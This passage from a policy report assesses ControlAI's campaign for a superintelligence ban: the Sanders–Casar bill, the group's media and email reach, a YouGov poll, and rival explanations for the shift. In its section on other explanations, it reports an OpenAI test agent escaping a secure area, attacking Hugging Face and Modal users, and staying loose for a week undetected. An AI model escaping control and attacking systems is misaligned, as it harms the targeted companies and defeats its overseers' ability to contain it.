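The Canadian government has not adopted ControlAI's demand and has concentrated on more immediate problems. On 10 June it introduced Bill C-34, which would give the companies behind AI chatbots a duty to act responsibly, according to insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026). In September an Anthropic researcher resigned and said that people in the industry feared AI could "kill us all". The AI minister, Evan Solomon, replied that solutions existed and that the government was following the matter closely, according to The Canadian Press' *AI minister says solutions exist after Anthropic researcher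 quits over safety fears* (2026).

### The United States

Most of the companies trying to build superintelligence are American, so Congress matters more to ControlAI's aim than any other legislature. Yet the group had some of its thinnest staffing there. By spring 2026 it reported briefing 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices in five months, with one person doing the work for most of that time.

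Eighteen members is about 3% of Congress, and most of the other meetings were with staff. Congressional aides have more influence than British ones because they draft bills and advise members on how to vote. Meeting them therefore matters more than it might seem, but it is not comparable with Buteau's 135 lawmakers. ControlAI's page on its American work gives a combined figure of more than 100 members and staff since mid-2025. By August the group's total for all four countries had passed 400 lawmakers, but it published no separate figure for the United States and no count of American supporters.

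ControlAI had more reach among American voters. About three-quarters of the more than 200,000 people on its mailing list live in the United States, and the group gives them tools for writing to their representatives.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

On 23 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban any system that exceeds human cognitive ability or could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, according to ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). The bill would halt development of the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and developers would then need federal approval to deploy such systems. Some violations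 would carry up to 20 years in prison.

The bill also covers what it calls precursors. It lists six characteristics that could lead to superintelligence and would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. In the libertarian magazine Reason, Del Schlangen objected that the provision would outlaw models already in use, because the bill's sponsors had said that today's AI could automate research and hack into computers. His reading of the text seems right. A supporter could reply that the bill is meant to halt such systems, but it would then ban much of today's frontier AI as well as a future superintelligence.

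ABC News considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027, unless both houses pass it first. Its sponsors were also thinking about the next elections. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives wanted potential presidential candidates to prioritize the issue. By November Casar was proposing a "skinny bill" for the new Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems. He thought it might attract some Republicans.

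ControlAI may have contributed to the Sanders–Casar bill. The group says on its website that it has written a draft bill for the United States. Its British draft, on which Sobel's bill was based, bans precursors and punishes recklessness, as the Sanders–Casar bill does. Leahy had also used the word "precursors" in Ottawa the previous December.

The two texts differ on central points, however. ControlAI's British draft defines superintelligence by its ability to defeat the institutions of the state, whereas the American bill uses human cognitive ability and the power to disempower humanity. The British draft has no equivalent of the American bill's general pause or new department. Sanders also had other sources of advice. He hosted an expert briefing for colleagues the week before, and employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill. In Britain, Fairfax and other peers thanked ControlAI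 by name, but no similar acknowledgement from Sanders or Casar is known. Without one, or a published American draft from ControlAI to compare with the bill, there is no good basis for crediting ControlAI with it.

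## Media reach and the wider debate on superintelligence

Besides briefing politicians, ControlAI tries to reach voters through journalists, YouTube creators and email, partly so that politicians will hear about superintelligence from their constituents. For December 2024 to January 2026, Andrea reports 18 media publications resulting from the group's work, 14 videos made with content creators, and more than 160,000 messages that over 30,000 people sent to British and American lawmakers.

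### What the figures measure

The figure of 18 counts pieces of coverage, so it doesn't show how many people read them, and it relies on ControlAI's own judgement of which ones it brought about. Coverage isn't always favourable. ControlAI's home page links to a Washington Post report from April 2026 that quotes several critics of the wider movement.

The creators' channels have more than 20 million subscribers in total, but views are a better measure of reach because many subscribers never watch a given video, and anyone who follows two of the channels is counted twice. The Washington Post report, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), gives 1.6 million views for one collaboration and 1.8 million for another, an episode of the science series SciShow. If all 14 videos had done as well, they would have had about 24 million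 views, but these two were probably among the most successful. Their figures still show why ControlAI works with creators, since all the videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026.

The 160,000 messages average about five per person. An American has two senators and a representative, so someone who wrote to all three twice would have sent six. About a quarter of the 200,000 people on ControlAI's mailing list are in Britain, and according to lgonza they had sent more than 10,000 emails by May 2026. The great majority of the messages therefore probably went to American lawmakers.

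lgonza estimates that emails produced 5 to 10 signatories in Britain, or roughly one for every 1,000 to 2,000 sent, a far lower yield than that of the briefings. ControlAI tells visitors to its home page that more than 125 lawmakers support the campaign "in part, because they have received thousands of messages from people like you". Emails may have persuaded some lawmakers to accept a briefing, an indirect effect that lgonza's estimate would not count. But the number of emails was small by the standards of British campaigning. About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs during Friends of the Earth's Big Ask.

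### Paid videos

ControlAI briefs creators about superintelligence, helps them produce videos, and pays for at least some of them. One was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". The Future of Life Institute also funds media work. It had funded 30 projects by April 2026 and planned to spend $100,000 a month.

The SciShow sponsorship was public. A video attacking the episode, *SciShow Is Lying to You about AI. Here are the receipts*, investigates ControlAI as the sponsor. It is less clear how many of the 14 videos ControlAI paid for, or how the other creators labelled them. Some campaigning on the other side was harder to trace. Two lifestyle influencers promoted American AI for a group called Build American AI and labelled their videos as advertisements without saying who had paid, according to WIRED reporting quoted by Tech Oversight (2026), which campaigns against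 big technology companies.

The attack on SciShow accused the industry of using hypothetical extinction risks to distract people from present problems such as disinformation. This is hard to believe of ControlAI, which wants life sentences for people who build what the leading AI companies are trying to build. Political funds backed by Meta and OpenAI have also attacked AI safety campaigners as "doomers". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, made the narrower criticism that many in the movement risk being too cosy with AI companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would hurt them. This seems to apply less to ControlAI, whose bill would hurt the companies a great deal.

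Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI & Digital Policy, raised a better objection, that the money flowing to opposing AI camps had polarised policymakers when AI's effects on civil rights needed more of their attention. The Washington Post added that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims of imminent danger to humanity, though it cited no survey.

Miotti said in defence that the public has a "massive awareness gap" and now gets much of its information from creators. Hank Green, who presented the SciShow episode that ControlAI paid for, replied that he wanted to expose his viewers to a variety of views, and pointed to unsponsored interviews with critics of AI hype. He himself leaned towards thinking that "it's silly to think AI would kill us".

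### The YouGov poll

On 6 February 2025, TIME published the results of a poll that ControlAI had commissioned from YouGov and reported that 16 British lawmakers had signed the campaign statement. YouGov surveyed 2,344 adults online on 16 and 17 January and weighted the answers to represent UK adults. The results below come from Perrigo's *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (2025) and ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results*.

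| Proposal | Support |
|---|---|
| Make developers prove their systems are safe before release | 87% |
| Require AISI to test advanced models | 82% |
| Monitor large computing clusters | 76% |
| Prohibit AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Make AISI a regulator | 74% |
| License AI development | 71% |
| Prohibit AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| Prohibit AI that is smarter than humans | 60% |

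Support was lower for proposals closer to ControlAI's central demand, but a clear majority still backed a ban. Results in polls like this depend on the exact wording, which ControlAI's summary mostly paraphrases. According to the summary, one comparison had respondents weigh the "current unregulated approach" against a government framework "designed to prevent potential dangers". Few people would choose the first when the options are described that way. Neither account mentions respondents being told of any downside, such as slower growth or losing access to new models.

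Surveys by other organisations suggest that the wording alone did not produce the result. Center for Data Innovation (2024), a technology think tank, reported that only 21% of UK adults thought trying to create superintelligence was a good idea, and that 40% had not known the leading labs were trying to. In an American poll released in October 2025, 30% said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, and another 34% wanted proof beforehand that people could control it, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The British survey predates nearly all of ControlAI's parliamentary campaign, so public scepticism was already there.

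People have also been growing more worried about AI, according to research published by King's College London, which found that even the heaviest users were ambivalent. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described the same trend in September 2026, after a week of alarming news. But the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked extinction lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships. Many people will tell a pollster they support a ban, but they may not press their MP for one.

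### How far the debate has moved

The Overton window is the range of policies that politicians can advocate without seeming extreme. It clearly widened on superintelligence. In late 2024, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator known to have signed a warning of extinction from AI. Two years later, legislators in Britain and the United States had introduced bills to ban superintelligence, and dozens of British and Canadian parliamentarians had asked for a ban. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

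ControlAI also became bolder in public. In the TIME article on its poll, Miotti asked for "narrow, targeted, surgical AI regulation". In September 2026, TIME published *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026). The poll had already tested support for a ban, so the main change was probably in what Miotti thought politicians were ready to hear.

Governments have not accepted the idea of banning superintelligence. Stan reports that Burnham's government responded to the September letter by saying a ban was not the right approach. But ministers had begun to argue about the idea on its merits, and the AI minister said that Britain had in effect already banned superintelligence, which suggests he did not think the idea was absurd.

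### Other explanations for the shift

Several events could have influenced politicians without ControlAI's help. The table lists the main ones with the number of British signatories at the time. The two figures for autumn 2025 are estimates that assume ControlAI recruited signatories at a steady rate between its published totals.

| Date | Event | ControlAI's UK signatories |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | AI scientists and company heads warn of extinction | Campaign not yet begun |
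| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* becomes a bestseller | About 70 |
| October 2025 | Statement on Superintelligence | About 80 |
| July 2026 | OpenAI reveals that its agent attacked another company | Over 125 |
| September 2026 | An Anthropic researcher's resignation post spreads worldwide | Over 125 |

The 2023 warning made the subject respectable, and ControlAI relies on it heavily. But by late 2024 it had led only one legislator to speak out. This supports ControlAI's view that somebody had to take the warning to politicians in person.

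The Statement on Superintelligence is a closer rival to ControlAI's campaign because it asked for a ban. The Future of Life Institute organised it, and hundreds of public figures signed, from Prince Harry to Donald Trump's former aide Steve Bannon, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). Browne, the former defence secretary who supports ControlAI, also signed, so both campaigns may have contributed to his call for a prohibition. But about two-thirds of ControlAI's British signatories had joined before the statement appeared, and recruitment slowed afterwards.

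*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The book seems to have mattered more in the United States. Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress in January 2026, according to Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026).

Faster progress in AI made all these warnings easier to believe. In spring 2026 Anthropic said that Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking abilities, was too dangerous for general release. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July.

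Late that month OpenAI disclosed that an agent it was testing had escaped a secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. The agent had reportedly been loose for a week before OpenAI realised, according to Ahmed, and someone had already reported the attack to the FBI. Reuters then revealed that the agent had also tried to compromise users of another company, Modal. In August an investigation by the evaluation group METR showed that the episode was much worse than the first announcements implied.

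ControlAI and its supporters used these events in their advocacy. Baroness Berger complained to Ahmed that she had to scroll far down to find news of the attack, and Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". In *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, Perrigo (2026) linked the British and American bills to fears of AI escaping human control.

The incidents may well explain why so many MPs and peers were willing to support ControlAI's British bill in September, but they do not explain where the bill came from. By June ControlAI was already inviting parliamentarians to table it and displaying an endorsement of it by the actor Stephen Fry.

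Warnings from inside the companies reached by far the largest audience. In early September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His post had more than 110 million views on X within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, publicly backed him, putting the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10% and saying Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control.

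Coxon's post on X had more than thirty times as many views as ControlAI's two sponsored YouTube videos combined, though the comparison is rough because X counts a view when a post appears on someone's screen. He and Hubinger probably did more for public awareness in a week than ControlAI had done in two years. They can't have inspired either bill, since Sanders had announced his on 3 September and ControlAI had drafted Sobel's months before. They could have influenced the letter to Burnham on 11 September, because some of its signatories may have read the news that week.

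### Evidence that points to ControlAI

In Britain, politicians credited ControlAI's briefings and reused its wording. This is better evidence of the group's influence than timing alone, which cannot separate its effect from that of other events. Four peers acknowledged its help in the Lords debates, and Sobel introduced a bill that the group had drawn up, as Pinsent Masons reported.

The American evidence is much weaker. Sanders had made a viral video about superhuman AI with Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic engineer who runs the nonprofit Palisade Research, so he was learning about the subject from people outside ControlAI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's official summary of the bill, covers AI that could disempower humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". ControlAI's British draft contains a similar idea, but anyone worried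 about losing control to AI might arrive at it independently.

Members of Congress also introduced a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act in July, four months after ControlAI and Sobel published a "kill switch" amendment. The phrase is common, so its use in both doesn't show that the amendment inspired the act.
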